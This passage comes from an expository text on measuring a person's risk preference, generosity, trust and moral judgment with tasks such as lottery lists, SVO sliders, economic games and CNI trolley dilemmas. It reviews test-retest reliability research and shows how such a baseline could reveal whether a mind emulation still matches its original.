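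The simplest measure takes a few seconds. The tester asks people to rate themselves from 0 to 10 on whether they are generally prepared to take risks or try to avoid them. Arslan, Brümmer and colleagues (2020), in *How people know their risk preference*, asked 3,493 people in Germany this question and then what they had been thinking about when they answered. Many described investments, relationships, driving or their careers, and mostly things they had chosen to do. Of those who mentioned an identifiable risk, 53% clearly described one they had taken and only 2% one they had avoided. The researchers then had other people read these explanations and guess the writers' ratings. The guesses correlated with the real ratings at 0.27, which is modest but shows that the ratings were related to the events people remembered.

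### What happens when people take all of these

Bagaïni and colleagues compared 358 measures of risk preference, sorted into three kinds. The reliabilities are estimates from their model, each with a 95% credible interval.

| Kind of measure | Example | Reliability | Average correlation with others of the same kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated propensity | Rating one's own willingness to take risks | 0.61 (0.52 to 0.70) | 0.41 |
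| Reported frequency | Number of alcoholic drinks in the past week | 0.60 (0.42 to 0.78) | 0.21 |
| Behavioural task | Choosing lotteries, pumping balloons | 0.25 (0.17 to 0.34) | 0.20 |

Measures of different kinds correlated at about 0.1 or less. The frequency measures ranged from 0.91 for smoking to 0.18 for ethical matters. Despite its high figure, smoking may be a poor baseline item, because reported frequencies depend on opportunity as well as preference. Emulation would change a person's opportunities, and an emulation may have no access to cigarettes.

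Particular pairs of tests agree just as badly. *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability* (Zhu, Shou and Smithson, 2025) summarises an earlier comparison of three measures. The Holt and Laury list correlated at only 0.16 to 0.17 with another lottery task, and the two tasks correlated at 0.09 to 0.14 with the single self-rating. In another comparison, any two of these measures agreed on whether a person was risk-averse, neutral or risk-seeking for only about 55% of people.

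Noise could explain some of this, because two unreliable measures of the same thing will disagree. Zhu and colleagues give the standard correction:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of the first × reliability of the second)

For a self-rating and a behavioural task, the corrected correlation is 0.1 / √(0.61 × 0.25), or about 0.26, so they would have little in common even without the noise. For two behavioural tasks, it is 0.20 / 0.25 = 0.80, so without the noise they would be nearly interchangeable. I would not trust the second figure much, since it combines averages from different sets of studies. Eight tasks that Frey and colleagues gave to the same people correlated below 0.10 with one another, and their six-month reliabilities ran from 0.29 to 0.63. Even if both tasks in a pair had a reliability of only 0.29, the corrected correlation would be at most 0.34.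 Bagaïni and colleagues also found that reliability explained less than 1% of the variation in how well pairs of measures agreed.

### One trait, several, or a product of the task

Some psychologists think a single trait lies behind the scattered results. *Brain–Behavior Associations for Risk Taking Depend on the Measures Used* describes a statistical model that extracted a general factor, R, from 39 measures completed by the same people. R accounted for 61% of the variance that the model explained. In 109 people retested after six months, its reliability was 0.85, well above that of most single tasks. But the model also needed seven narrower factors, including one just for choices among lotteries. Arslan and colleagues point out that stated preferences suggested a general factor but laboratory tasks did not, so R may largely reflect how people describe themselves.

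Others think people have several risk preferences, such as one for health and another for money. *General risk preference comes up short when predicting risk-taking frequency* (Asp, Abed and Millroth, 2026) reports a survey of 760 people about how often they took various everyday risks. Impulsivity was the best predictor, followed by sensation seeking and attitudes to health and social risks. Once the model included these, general risk preference added little. All the data were self-reports collected on one occasion, so they can't show which of these traits causes the risk-taking.

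The third possibility is that the task produces part of the preference. Bagaïni and colleagues suggest that laboratory tasks may be so tightly structured that they override people's ordinary tendencies, and that skill with numbers may affect the scores. A cautious man who is good at arithmetic might choose the riskier lottery because he has worked out that its average payout is higher.

This dispute matters a lot for predicting whether a person will start a business or take up climbing, but less for comparing an emulation with its original, because both take the same test. If a woman is cautious only when she sees a list of lotteries, a faithful emulation of her should be cautious then too. The dispute does limit what testers can conclude from a mismatch. If the emulation's lottery choices change and nothing else does, they have found a difference in how it chooses lotteries, and they shouldn't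 conclude that it has become reckless in general.

### Whether a steady self-rating is a better baseline

The self-rating is much more reliable than the lottery list. But people seem to base their rating on remembered events, so, like other questionnaire answers, it may reflect a self-image that the emulation has inherited. The emulation could give the original's rating of 7 and still turn down every risk it is now offered. About 10% of the participants whom Arslan and colleagues asked how they arrived at their rating also said they had thought about how they would like to be, and an emulation might share that ideal.

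The rating is still useful. An outsider who sees a man take a dangerous job can't tell whether he enjoys danger or needs the money, but the man himself usually can, and his rating can take account of it. The rating records a stated preference well but is poor at detecting a recent change in motivation. Lottery choices depend less on what a person remembers about his life, so they could reveal such a change sooner if testers collect enough of them to average out the noise.

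Arslan and colleagues also asked people to list the biggest risks they had taken in the past year. The original could do the same at each baseline session. The emulation could later rate its willingness to take risks twice, once based on its whole life and once based only on what it had done since the scan. A large gap between the two ratings would give the testers a reason to look closer, although the emulation's new circumstances might explain it.

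### What to put in the battery

Delay discounting should be the first task chosen. Thirty choices, as in Escobar and colleagues' procedure, should take only a few minutes, so the original could complete the task in every session. The sums, delays and currency should stay the same, or nearly so. Bruder and colleagues wrote three sets of 96 questions with the same average delay and later sum. Switching between sets like these changes the questions without changing the difficulty, and makes it harder for people to repeat remembered answers. The order of tasks should also stay fixed, because the review of 34 studies found that people discounted the reward in whichever task came first more steeply.

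A second version of the test with a reward other than money would be worth adding if the emulation could enjoy that reward too. Food is the best-studied choice, but it only works if the emulation can eat. Concert tickets or time with a friend might work better, though researchers would first have to check that they give reliable results.

One ten-row list is too coarse a measure of willingness to take risks. The original could complete several lists with different prizes, so that the switching points fall at different values of ρ, and the testers could use the first session to decide where to add finer steps. For example, someone who switches between rows 6 and 7 could get extra rows with chances of 62%, 64%, 66% and 68%. Averaging the results across lists would cancel some of the noise, and including a row like Holt and Laury's last one in each list would catch misunderstandings. The testers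 should record every choice, because the total number of safe choices doesn't show where the person switched back.

The self-rating takes almost no time, so there is no reason to leave it out. Bagaïni and colleagues found measures with several questions considerably more reliable than single questions, which favours asking separately about money, health, work and social life. If time is short, the balloon task is the best one to drop, because it mixes learning with risk-taking and the original person can do it as a beginner only once.

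## Measuring generosity, fairness and trust with economic games

Discount rates and lottery choices record what a person wants for themselves. Economists measure how much someone cares about other people with economic games, which ask the person to share money with a stranger under fixed rules. The games are quick and involve actual decisions, but researchers who retested the same people disagree about how consistently each person plays.

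### The rules

*The NZAVS Economic Decisions Project* (Claessens, 2020) describes online versions of these games that 1,045 adults in New Zealand played in 2019. The players were anonymous, earned 3.5 New Zealand cents a point and answered a question about the rules before each game. Everyone made the choices for both roles, A and B, before the computer paired them up. 631 of them played again in 2020.

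| Choice | Rules | What researchers take it to show | Average, 2019 | Average, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator game | A has 100 points and gives B as many as A likes. B has none and no say. | Altruism | 38 given | 36 given |
| Ultimatum game, as A | A offers B part of 100 points. If B refuses, both get nothing. | Fairness and cooperation | 46 offered | 46 offered |
| Ultimatum game, as B | B names the smallest offer B would accept. | Willingness to pay to punish unfairness | 36 | 34 |
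| Trust game, as A | Both have 50 points. A sends B all 50 or none, and the researchers triple whatever A sends. | Trust | 70% sent | 71% sent |
| Trust game, as B | If A sends, B has 200 points and returns between 0 and 150. | Reciprocity | 77 returned | 77 returned |

In 2019, players took an average of 22 minutes to complete a set of eight economic games. Their average results changed little over a year, though individual players' results may have changed more.

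### Beliefs about the partner

In the dictator game B cannot respond, so A doesn't need to guess what B will do. An ultimatum offer is harder to interpret, because a selfish player who expects strangers to refuse anything below 40 will offer 40 and look fair-minded. The New Zealand players offered 8 points more in the ultimatum game than they gave away in the dictator game, probably in part to avoid a refusal.

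The sender in the trust game also has to guess. Suppose a woman values each point that goes to a stranger at w of a point for herself, and she expects to get b points back if she sends her 50. Leaving aside any dislike of risk, her two options are worth

keep: 50 + 50w

send: b + w(200 − b)

so she sends if

b > (50 − 150w) / (1 − w)

If she is completely selfish (w = 0), she sends only if she expects more than 50 points back. If w is 0.2, she sends if she expects more than 25, so she would send if she expected 40. An emulation with the same w that expects only 20 will keep its points, although it cares about strangers as much as she did. It might well expect less, for example because it doubts that people feel obliged to repay an emulation. A tester who saw only the choice could mistake a changed belief for a changed value. The model also leaves out attitudes to risk, and a change in those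 could also make the emulation keep its points. Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi (2019) call trust an elusive concept that remains hard to quantify in *Trust Games and Beyond*, their review of the game's limitations.

Before each player chooses, testers could ask how many points they expect back. Testers could also rely more on choices made when the partner's behaviour is already settled, such as B's return in the trust game and B's smallest acceptable offer in the ultimatum game. In both, B responds to a particular move by A.

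### The six sliders

Social value orientation is the weight a person gives to someone else's payoff relative to their own. The standard slider measure estimates it from six choices about how many points the person and a stranger each get, and the stranger can't respond to any of them. For each choice, the person picks a position on a line between two allocations. The table shows the allocations at the ends of each line, with the person's own points first. The last two columns show the picks of two imaginary players, one who likes equal shares and one who cares only about his own points.

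| Slider | From | To | Equal sharer | Selfish player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85 / 85 | 85 / 15 | 85 / 85 | 85 / 85 |
| 2 | 85 / 15 | 100 / 50 | 100 / 50 | 100 / 50 |
| 3 | 50 / 100 | 85 / 85 | 85 / 85 | 85 / 85 |
| 4 | 50 / 100 | 85 / 15 | 63 / 68 | 85 / 15 |
| 5 | 100 / 50 | 50 / 100 | 75 / 75 | 100 / 50 |
| 6 | 100 / 50 | 85 / 85 | 85 / 85 | 100 / 50 |

The score is an angle:

angle = arctan[(average given to the other − 50) / (average kept − 50)]

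The equal sharer keeps 82.2 points on average and gives 74.7, for an angle of about 37 degrees. The selfish player keeps 92.5 and gives 55.8, for an angle of about 8 degrees. (He keeps the same amount wherever he sets slider 1, so he could as easily have left the stranger with 15 there.) Researchers label scores below −12 degrees competitive, −12 to 22 individualistic, 22 to 57 prosocial, and anything higher altruistic. Most people are individualistic or prosocial, and scores cluster around the angles of these two imaginary players.

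### Four years of retests

Frei, Wehrli and colleagues (2025) ran the longest follow-up, reported in *Test–retest reliability of the SVO-Slider Measure and other psychometric measures*. They recruited 1,009 Americans through an online job site in 2015 and tested them in six waves over four years, with fewer returning as time went on. Besides the sliders and a dictator game, the tests included a prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate. Each gets 60 points if both cooperate and 20 if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player gets nothing and the other gets 100. Participants also reported how often in the past year they had done 14 kinds of good deed, such as giving food or money to a homeless person. The figures are rank-order stabilities from this study.

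| Measure | After two years | After four years |
|---|---|---|
| Six sliders | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Dictator game | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| Reported good deeds | 0.70 | 0.71 |

The sliders may do better than the dictator game partly because they ask for six decisions instead of one. By the Spearman-Brown formula, six dictator decisions with independent errors would raise a stability of 0.45 to 0.83. Errors in answers given in one sitting are not that independent, but the dictator game still seems to be less stable because it is short. The prisoner's dilemma is just as short and also depends on what each player expects the other to do.

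People were more consistent over time in whether they considered the stranger at all than in how far they went. The slider running from altruism to competitiveness (slider 4) had stabilities of 0.57 after two years and 0.55 after four. On slider 3, which asks people who care about the stranger how much they would give up, the figures were 0.38 and 0.24. On slider 2, where the options are selfish or spiteful, they were 0.26 and 0.31. Frei and colleagues conclude that considering other people is a lasting tendency, while its exact form depends more on the situation.

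A simpler explanation may be that nearly everyone answers sliders 2 and 3 the same way. In a Dutch sample, people kept about 99.5 of a possible 100 points on slider 2 and about 83 of a possible 85 on slider 3. With so little spread, a few small changes are enough to change how people rank, as in the reliability paradox. Frei and colleagues also found that answers to slider 3 differed no more after long gaps than after short ones. If people were really drifting in how far they would go, the differences would probably grow with time, so this result fits the low spread better.

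Slider 2 could still reveal a large departure from the original, like the question about injuring a child for money. Someone who moves the slider to the 85 / 15 end gives up 15 points to take 35 from a stranger. Testers should be alarmed if the emulation did this repeatedly and the original never had.

### One person's margin on the sliders

The Dutch data come from *Assessing the test-retest reliability of the social value orientation slider measure* (de Matos Fernandes, Bakker and Dijkstra, 2022), in which 495 adults were given the sliders every month for six months, with imaginary payoffs. Among the 230 who completed every wave, the ICC was 0.78. With a standard deviation of 13 degrees, the smallest detectable change is about 17 degrees. The equal sharer and the selfish player are about 30 degrees apart, so the test would probably detect a mismatch between an original of one kind and an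 emulation of the other. It would usually miss a shift of about 15 degrees.

That margin fits few people. If errors were normally distributed with the spread the ICC implies, about 9% of scores would be within one degree of the previous month's. In the Dutch data, about half were that close, while 7% moved by more than 13.6 degrees. On this measure especially, testers should judge the emulation by the original's own variation between sessions.

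De Matos Fernandes and colleagues excluded about 14% of responses because the answers contradicted one another or pointed in no clear direction. The remaining data therefore look more consistent than people's answers usually are, but the same check could be useful for testing an emulation. If the original person's answers were always coherent and the emulation's weren't, confusion would be a better first guess than a change in preferences.

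### Where individuals look unsteady

Three studies are less reassuring about individuals. In the first, *Variability in repeated economic games* (Safra, Lettinga and colleagues, 2022), 275 people played 16 trust games every two days for three weeks and filled in a questionnaire about how far they trusted others. Their answers to the questionnaire were stable, but their play in the trust games varied. Averaging over 16 games in a sitting should cancel much of the noise in single choices, so something probably changed between days, perhaps people's mood or what they expected of their partner. People also changed in different ways, so the testers could not correct for these changes by subtracting an average trend.

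In the second, Volk, Thöni and Ruigrok (2012), in *Temporal stability and psychological foundations of cooperation preferences*, used a public goods game, in which members of a group decide how much to put into a shared pot. Each of four players starts with 20 tokens, and the payoff is

20 − own contribution + 0.4 × everyone's contributions

Each token a player put in the pot returned only 0.4 tokens to that player but 1.6 to the group as a whole. The researchers asked each player to fill in a table saying what they would contribute if the others gave an average of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 20 tokens, so that the answers wouldn't depend on what the player believed the others would give. They classed people who gave more when others gave more as conditional cooperators and those who always gave nothing as free riders, and put everyone else in a third group.

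Volk and colleagues tested the same 68 people three times over five months. Half of them stayed the same type throughout, compared with 22% expected by chance. The share of each type in the group hardly changed, but more than half of those who began as free riders had changed type by the second session. Predicting that everybody would keep their type from the second session would have been right for 69% of people in the third, compared with 56% for predicting that everybody would be a conditional cooperator. The types are also coarse, since a conditional cooperator could become much less generous and still count as one.

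The most worrying result for a baseline comes from *The dynamics of behavior in modified dictator games* (Brosig-Koch, Riechmann and Weimann, 2017), in which 35 students played the games three times, four weeks apart. In one set of games, the student and a stranger each began with 500 lab cents, and the student could take any amount of the stranger's money. Students took an average of 302 cents in the first wave, 425 in the second and 496 in the third. They met new strangers each time, got no feedback and knew that the experimenters could not link choices to names. Only the students who were selfish from the start were consistent.

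Brosig-Koch and colleagues offer two explanations, which imply different baselines. The students may have given at first because they thought the experimenter expected it, and stopped once they saw that nobody reacted. In that case the later sessions show what they really wanted. The other explanation is moral licensing, in which people who have behaved well feel entitled to behave selfishly afterwards. The early generosity could then have been sincere. An earlier paper on these games, *Selfish in the end?* (Brosig, Riechmann and Weimann, 2007), examines how much apparent generosity in experiments is an artefact of the laboratory.

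Other groups have not found such a steep drop. Volk and colleagues saw no significant change in average cooperation, the New Zealand players gave only 2 points less in their second dictator game, and the slider scores in the American panel fell by about 0.6 degrees a year. The steep drop may occur only when people can take money from someone, or only in those 35 students. A tester should still check for it, because an emulation that remembered the original's sessions would start where the original left off. Comparing it with the first session alone could make a faithful emulation look badly corrupted.

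### Why pooling changes the verdict

Researchers who combine choices from several games tend to report lasting social preferences. Peysakhovich, Nowak and Rand (2014) found that Americans who cooperated in one game tended to cooperate in others, and called this the cooperative phenotype. Reigstad, Strømland and Tinghög (2017), in *Extending the Cooperative Phenotype*, looked for it in Norway, Sweden and Austria as well as the United States. They sorted the Norwegians into types by their dictator and public goods choices, then measured each type's cooperation in other games about four months later. People who had given nothing in either game cooperated at about 30%, those who gave part of their money at about 50%, and those who gave everything at about 60%. In the American data, people who had given nothing cooperated at 21% in the later games.

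Averages like these combine many people, which helps to detect a difference between types but doesn't make any one person easier to predict. Reigstad and colleagues also calculated a stability score for each individual:

stability = 1 − |average cooperation at time 2 − average cooperation at time 1|

Scores above 0.67 counted as high, and 70.8% of responses qualified. But if cooperation were spread evenly between 0 and 1, two people picked at random would score that high about 55% of the time, and more often if most people gave about half. So the score is weak evidence that each person stayed the same.

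Pooling one person's choices across games is more useful. In Norway, dictator giving and public goods contributions correlated at only 0.22, so either game alone is a weak measure of a general willingness to cooperate. But if every game correlated with the others at 0.22, the Spearman-Brown formula would give an average of five games a reliability of 0.59, and an average of twenty 0.85. Those figures are probably too high, since the prisoner's dilemma correlated at just 0.05 with dictator giving and 0.13 with public goods contributions. Averaging still helps, because what the games have in common adds up while the quirks of each tend to cancel.

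Hedegaard, Kerschbamer and colleagues (2019), in *Distributional Preferences Explain Individual Behavior Across Games and Time*, tested whether people's choices about dividing money predict their behaviour in other games. Each person in a broad sample of Danes made 14 choices between 50 kroner for both people and an unequal split, half with the chooser ahead and half with the chooser behind. The choices show whether someone would give up money to help a person who has less, and whether they would do so for a person who has more. They predicted public goods contributions and repayment in a trust game better than any of 21 other characteristics, although the experiments were spread over more than a year. A standard dictator game predicted the same behaviour poorly. For the public goods game, the researchers also asked what people expected others to contribute and used the answers in their predictions,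 so someone who gave little because they expected others to give little was not automatically counted as selfish.

They cite similar work by Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk, who sorted students into strong altruists, moderate altruists and people who mainly dislike being behind others. Estimates of the students' preferences also predicted how they played a trust game and a game of reward and punishment. By contrast, Hedegaard and colleagues cite Blanco, Engelmann and Normann, who found that a model of inequality aversion predicted group behaviour well but individual behaviour less well.

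These findings are compatible with the unsteady play in the repeated trust games, because a person can have a lasting tendency that shows up in an average of many choices and still be unpredictable on any one day. For an emulation, the relevant comparison is between its average and the original's, each taken over several games and several days. Averaging over days may help less than expected, though. Safra and colleagues found that how trusting people said they were was related to their average play across all sessions, but also to their play in the first session alone.

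The battery should score cooperation and punishment separately rather than combine them into one score for niceness. *Cooperative and conformist behavioural preferences predict the dual dimensions of political ideology* (2023), a New Zealand study, found that play across a large set of games reflected two preferences, one for cooperating and one for punishing. Reigstad and colleagues likewise found little connection between the two in most of their comparisons. An emulation could share as freely as the original person did but no longer care whether anyone treats it unfairly, and a single score could miss that change.

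### Choosing games for one person

The six sliders belong in every baseline session because they are short, don't require guessing what the partner will do, and include a check for confusion. The Danish list of 14 choices would add detail about how the original feels about having more or less than the partner. In the ultimatum and trust games, the testers should give most weight to B's choices, and record A's choices only alongside a question about what the original expects B to do. If the original's generosity is still falling from one session to the next, the testers need to run more sessions until it levels off, or at least record the trend.

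All of these games involve strangers. Many people would give a stranger nothing but give their sister almost anything, and an emulation could lose that devotion and still set every slider the same way. The original could therefore repeat some of the sliders with a named friend or relative as the other person. Researchers have much less retest data on that version, so testers would have to judge how stable the answers are from the original's own repeated sessions.

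## Measuring moral judgment with sacrificial dilemmas

Psychologists use sacrificial dilemmas to study how someone weighs one life against several. These are short stories in which a person can harm one individual to prevent greater harm to others. The two most famous begin with a runaway trolley heading for five people. In the switch case, pulling a lever sends the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead. In the footbridge case, pushing a man off a bridge will kill him but stop the trolley. People are typically more willing to pull the lever than to push the man.

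Sacrificial dilemmas are quick to answer and need no partner, so the original could work through dozens before the scan. Researchers have given them to patients with frontal-lobe damage and volunteers taking serotonin drugs, and those results could help check the battery later. But a simple count of answers is hard to interpret, and many people answer the same dilemma differently a week later.

### Ways of asking

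Some researchers ask for a yes or no, and others ask for a rating. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), for example, used a seven-point scale from "Definitely should do it" to "Definitely should not do it" in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* A rating can show a small change of view, but it is unclear whether someone one step from the middle has an opinion or is undecided. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong therefore suggest that future studies of stability consider a two-way choice.

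Testers also have to choose whether to ask for a judgment ("Is it acceptable to push him?") or a decision ("Would you push him?"). Someone might think pushing is acceptable and still be sure they couldn't do it.

### What a single score mixes together

The usual score is the share of dilemmas in which the person accepts the sacrifice. Psychologists call accepting it utilitarian, after the theory that the right act does the most good overall, and refusing it deontological, after theories based on duties and rules. The labels fit philosophers fairly well. The Brains Blog's *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium* cites a survey in which consequentialist philosophers, who judge acts by their results, endorsed sacrificial harm more often than other philosophers did.

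People can give the same answer for very different reasons. People with more psychopathic traits also accept more sacrifices, and Gawronski and Ng (2024), in *Beyond Trolleyology*, think this is probably because they mind causing harm less, not because they care more about saving lives. A readiness to act also raises the score, because in the standard dilemmas the sacrifice always requires doing something. If the man were already falling from the bridge, and grabbing his arm would save him but doom the five, someone who opposes killing on principle should grab him, while someone who just dislikes intervening would not. The standard footbridge case can't distinguish these two people because both would refuse to push the man.

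### The CNI model

The CNI model separates sensitivity to consequences (C), sensitivity to moral norms (N) and a general preference for inaction (I). Each scenario comes in four variants. In one scenario, a hospital director has a student patient with a rare virus. In two variants, the director can give her a drug that would stop the virus spreading but kill her. In the other two, the director can send her home for treatment that would save her but might spread the virus. In each pair, the virus kills children and old people in one variant and only causes stomach cramps in the other.

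The model treats each answer as the result of up to three steps. With probability C, the person does whatever has the better overall result. If consequences don't settle it, then with probability N the person follows the norm, which forbids killing the student and requires saving her. If neither settles it, the person does nothing with probability I and acts with probability 1 − I. The chance of reaching the end of this sequence and acting anyway is

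L = (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I)

The table gives the chance of acting in each variant, with invented answers from the original person and a faulty emulation, each given ten scenarios.

| Action | Virus | Chance of acting | Original acts | Emulation acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give the drug, killing the student | Deadly | C + L | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Give the drug, killing the student | Cramps | L | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
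| Send her home, saving her | Cramps | C + (1 − C)N + L | 7 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Send her home, saving her | Deadly | (1 − C)N + L | 5 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

For the original, the first two rows give C = 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. The second and fourth rows give (1 − C)N = 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, so N = 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5. L is 0.1, which makes I 0.75. The same steps for the emulation give C = 0.2, N = 0 and I of about 0.88. The emulation no longer feels any duty to save the student and has become more passive. But its answers match the original's exactly in the first row, which has the same structure as the trolley problem, and the fault appears only in the rescue variants.

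Real answers rarely fit the model exactly, so analysts use software to find the closest values. This can fail with a single person, for example when every answer follows the consequences and leaves no data on the other two tendencies. The order of the model's steps is also arbitrary. If norms came first, the original person's same answers would give N = 0.4 and C = 0.33, with an equally good fit.

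Simple difference scores avoid both problems. The norm score is the share of rescue variants in which the person acts minus the share of killing variants in which they act. It is 12/20 − 4/20 = 0.4 for the original and 0 for the emulation. The consequence score is calculated the same way, by subtracting the share for variants where acting does more harm than good from the share for variants where it does more good than harm. It is 0.2 for both. Gawronski and Ng note that difference scores tend to correlate with one another, so testers should look at all of them together.

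Forty answers are still not many. If each answer were an independent draw at the original's usual rates, two norm scores from one session each would have to differ by about 0.38 to stand out from chance, so even a complete loss of N in the emulation would be barely detectable. Using four sessions for each score would halve the margin to 0.19. The margin would be narrower for people who hold settled opinions about particular dilemmas.

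### Steady tendencies and switched answers

Helzer, Fleeson and colleagues (2017), in *Once a Utilitarian, Consistently a Utilitarian?*, asked 122 adults to answer yes or no to five sacrificial dilemmas, and to do so again at least eight days later. Their average answers in the two sessions correlated at 0.66. Two further groups, of 130 and 327 people, made 32 judgments each across eight contexts known to shift people's answers. Participants kept their positions relative to one another, and averages over many decisions were almost perfectly consistent.

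Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong tested how stable single answers are by giving 288 people, nearly all British, the same six dilemmas twice, six to eight days apart. Ratings of the same dilemma correlated at 0.55 to 0.74, with an average of 0.66. They regard this as a replication of the earlier figure, but Helzer and colleagues correlated averages of five answers, which should be steadier than single ones. Single yes-or-no answers may therefore be noisier than single ratings.

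On the average dilemma, 14% of people reversed their judgment, crossing the scale's midpoint between thinking the agent should act and thinking the agent should not. Their ratings shifted a lot, by 3.6 points on average. The share who reversed ranged from 8% for a dilemma about organ transplants to 20% for one about gas. Between the second session and a third, again about a week later, the overall correlation was 0.74 and 12% reversed.

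These results are compatible because many people each reversed only one or two answers. Across the six dilemmas, 46% of people reversed none of their answers, 33% reversed one, 16% reversed two and about 5% reversed three or more. An emulation that reversed one answer would therefore not be unusual, but one that reversed three would be behaving like the least consistent 5% of people. The direction of the reversals also matters, because two towards sacrifice could be the start of a drift, while two that cancel out leave the average unchanged.

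Few of the reversals looked like considered changes of mind. People who reported changing their minds after thinking about or discussing the dilemmas accounted for only about 19% of the reversals. People who had reversed an answer between the first two sessions had nearly five times the odds of doing so between the next two, so many seem to have been wavering between answers. Rehren found in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* that dilemma answers were about as stable as answers to two moral questionnaires, so the problem is not specific to sacrificial dilemmas.

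The CNI scores have been more reliable on retest. Luke and Gawronski retested American online workers after a month and found correlations of 0.81 for C, 0.84 for N and 0.41 for I. By the earlier formula, the smallest detectable change would be about 1.2 SD for C, 1.1 SD for N and 2.1 SD for I, so the preference for inaction (I) is a poor baseline item by itself. For C and N, the correlation over the month was also higher than the consistency among answers within one session, which suggests that people return to the same views on particular dilemmas or remember their answers. That is a reason to give the emulation the same dilemmas the original answered.

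The best evidence on repeated measurement of individuals comes from Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*. They asked people which of two patients should get the only available kidney. In the larger of their two studies, the patients differed in features such as years of life gained, time on the waiting list and number of elderly dependents. Participants judged 60 pairs in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks, and six pairs came up twice in every session. The researchers switched the patients' sides and the order of their features to make the repeats harder to spot. They analysed the answers of the 52 people who gave at least 300.

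For each repeated pair, they calculated how often a person chose their usual patient. It was 99% or higher on the three easy pairs, but only 86% to 88% on the three controversial ones. Individuals ranged from 50%, meaning no preference, to 100%, and only five people never switched on any pair. If someone picks her usual patient 86% of the time, two of her answers to the same pair will disagree about 24% of the time. A perfect emulation would disagree with any one of her earlier answers just as often.

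People switched their answers mostly on close calls. Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight each person gave to each feature and added up the weights for each patient. People switched more often when the two totals were closer, and they took longer to give switched answers. On one pair, they averaged 13.7 seconds when they departed from their usual choice and 9.1 seconds when they kept to it. An emulation that switched on close calls would resemble its original, but one that twice gave the kidney to the wrong patient in an easy pair would need explaining.

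The researchers also fitted a model to each session and compared the models' predictions for millions of possible pairs of patients. Models of the same person from two sessions agreed on about 80% of pairs, and models of two different people agreed on about 73%. The gap is small, but the comparison understates it because the models of different people used data from all their sessions and were less noisy. Even a simulated participant who applied one fixed rule reached only 89% agreement between sessions. A baseline of kidney choices would need pooled answers from several sessions to distinguish the original person from a stranger.

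### Order, wording and mood

Small changes to a dilemma can shift people's answers. Bartels (2008), in *Principled Moral Sentiment and the Flexibility of Moral Judgment and Decision Making*, reports that features of the task can draw people's attention to moral rules or to consequences. Faiciuc (2025), in *Stability and Shift in Repeated Moral Judgments*, repeatedly gave 179 people a bridge dilemma, raising or lowering the number of lives saved. Most people never changed their answer. About a quarter either switched at some number or showed hysteresis, meaning that their switching point depended on whether the number was rising or falling. For people with hysteresis, a list that started at two lives could produce a different baseline from one that started at a hundred.

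Answers also change when people are asked "would you?" instead of "is it acceptable?" Gawronski and Ng pooled the CNI studies that compared the two questions and found that people asked "would you?" were less sensitive to norms (a correlation of −0.15 with question type) and more inclined to do nothing (0.22). In trolley problems these shifts cancel out, because the first makes people more likely to choose the sacrifice and the second less likely. If the wording changed between the original's sessions and the emulation's, a tester might see the same overall score and miss the changes in norm sensitivity and preference for inaction.

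Mood and beliefs can also affect answers. In the studies that Gawronski and Ng reviewed, happiness lowered sensitivity to norms and stress increased the preference for inaction. Uncertainty about the outcome had by far the largest effect on sensitivity to consequences. A newly started emulation might well be stressed, and it might doubt that the lever would work as described. Testers could ask how likely it thinks the stated outcome is, as with the trust game.

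### Whether strange cases show what a person values

Hardly anyone will ever face a runaway trolley, and critics argue that people don't take such stories seriously enough to answer as they would in life. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong accept that some of the switching they saw may be measurement error caused by this. If so, a person who answers trolley dilemmas carelessly might still be quite steady about real moral choices.

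More plausible stories partly answer this objection. The CNI scenarios draw on real events, such as the 2014 debate over bringing Kent Brantly, an American doctor with Ebola, home from Liberia. Answers to them are also somewhat related to conduct. Gawronski and Ng describe two studies in which people reported how many of 70 coin tosses they had predicted correctly and could lie to earn a bonus for themselves or money for charity. People with lower N scores lied more in both studies, but sensitivity to consequences did not predict lying for charity. Versions of the dilemmas with real stakes would be a harder test.

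Sacrificial dilemmas are artificial, but they hold the situation constant when an emulation is compared with its original. Ordinary life after the scan would present the emulation with different people, risks and duties, while the trolley story would still have five people on one track and one on the other. If the emulation's answers fell well outside the original's usual range, something would have changed, even if the dilemma had never mattered to either of them. The answers alone would not show what the change means. An emulation without a body might answer "Would you push the man off the footbridge?" differently because the question now seems absurd. Also asking whether it is acceptable for somebody else to push him would help to distinguish this from a change in moral judgment.

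### What to record

The original should answer many varied dilemmas, including ones where the norm calls for action. According to *To kill or not to kill*, researchers expanded the CNI battery from 24 dilemmas to 48 to make it more suitable for studying individual differences. An abduction scenario showed no effect of norms, and Gawronski and Ng report a recommendation to drop its four dilemmas, which leaves 44. *Perceived Stress and Society-Wide Moral Judgment* describes a version of the model that scores individuals, and testers could report these scores alongside the difference scores. As with the sliders, a few extra dilemmas could involve a named friend or relative.

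Every session should repeat some items, both easy ones and close calls. For a finer record, testers could vary the number of lives saved to find where the original's answer changes, shuffling the numbers to limit the effect of ascending or descending order. The wording, question form and response scale should stay the same. Characters' names can change between sessions, as in Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's study, to make repeats harder to recognise.

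After each answer, the original should rate their confidence, because a reversal by the emulation is much weaker evidence of a fault if the original was 55% confident than if they were 95% confident. It would also help to have them rate how strongly they see the issue as a moral one. In five studies covering 19 topics, Luttrell and Togans (2021) found that attitudes people saw as moral were more stable, even after controlling for certainty.

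Reasons are worth recording because they can distinguish people who give the same answers. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) describes interviews in which participants chose which of two patients should receive a kidney and said which facts about a patient should and should not count. If the original said that a criminal record should never count, testers could check the emulation's choices against that rule. However, *Thinking About Reasons for One’s Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms* reports that people who think about their reasons before choosing give more weight to norms, so the original should finish all the dilemmas in the last baseline session before explaining any of them. The emulation should follow the same order.

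## Recording stated values with questionnaires

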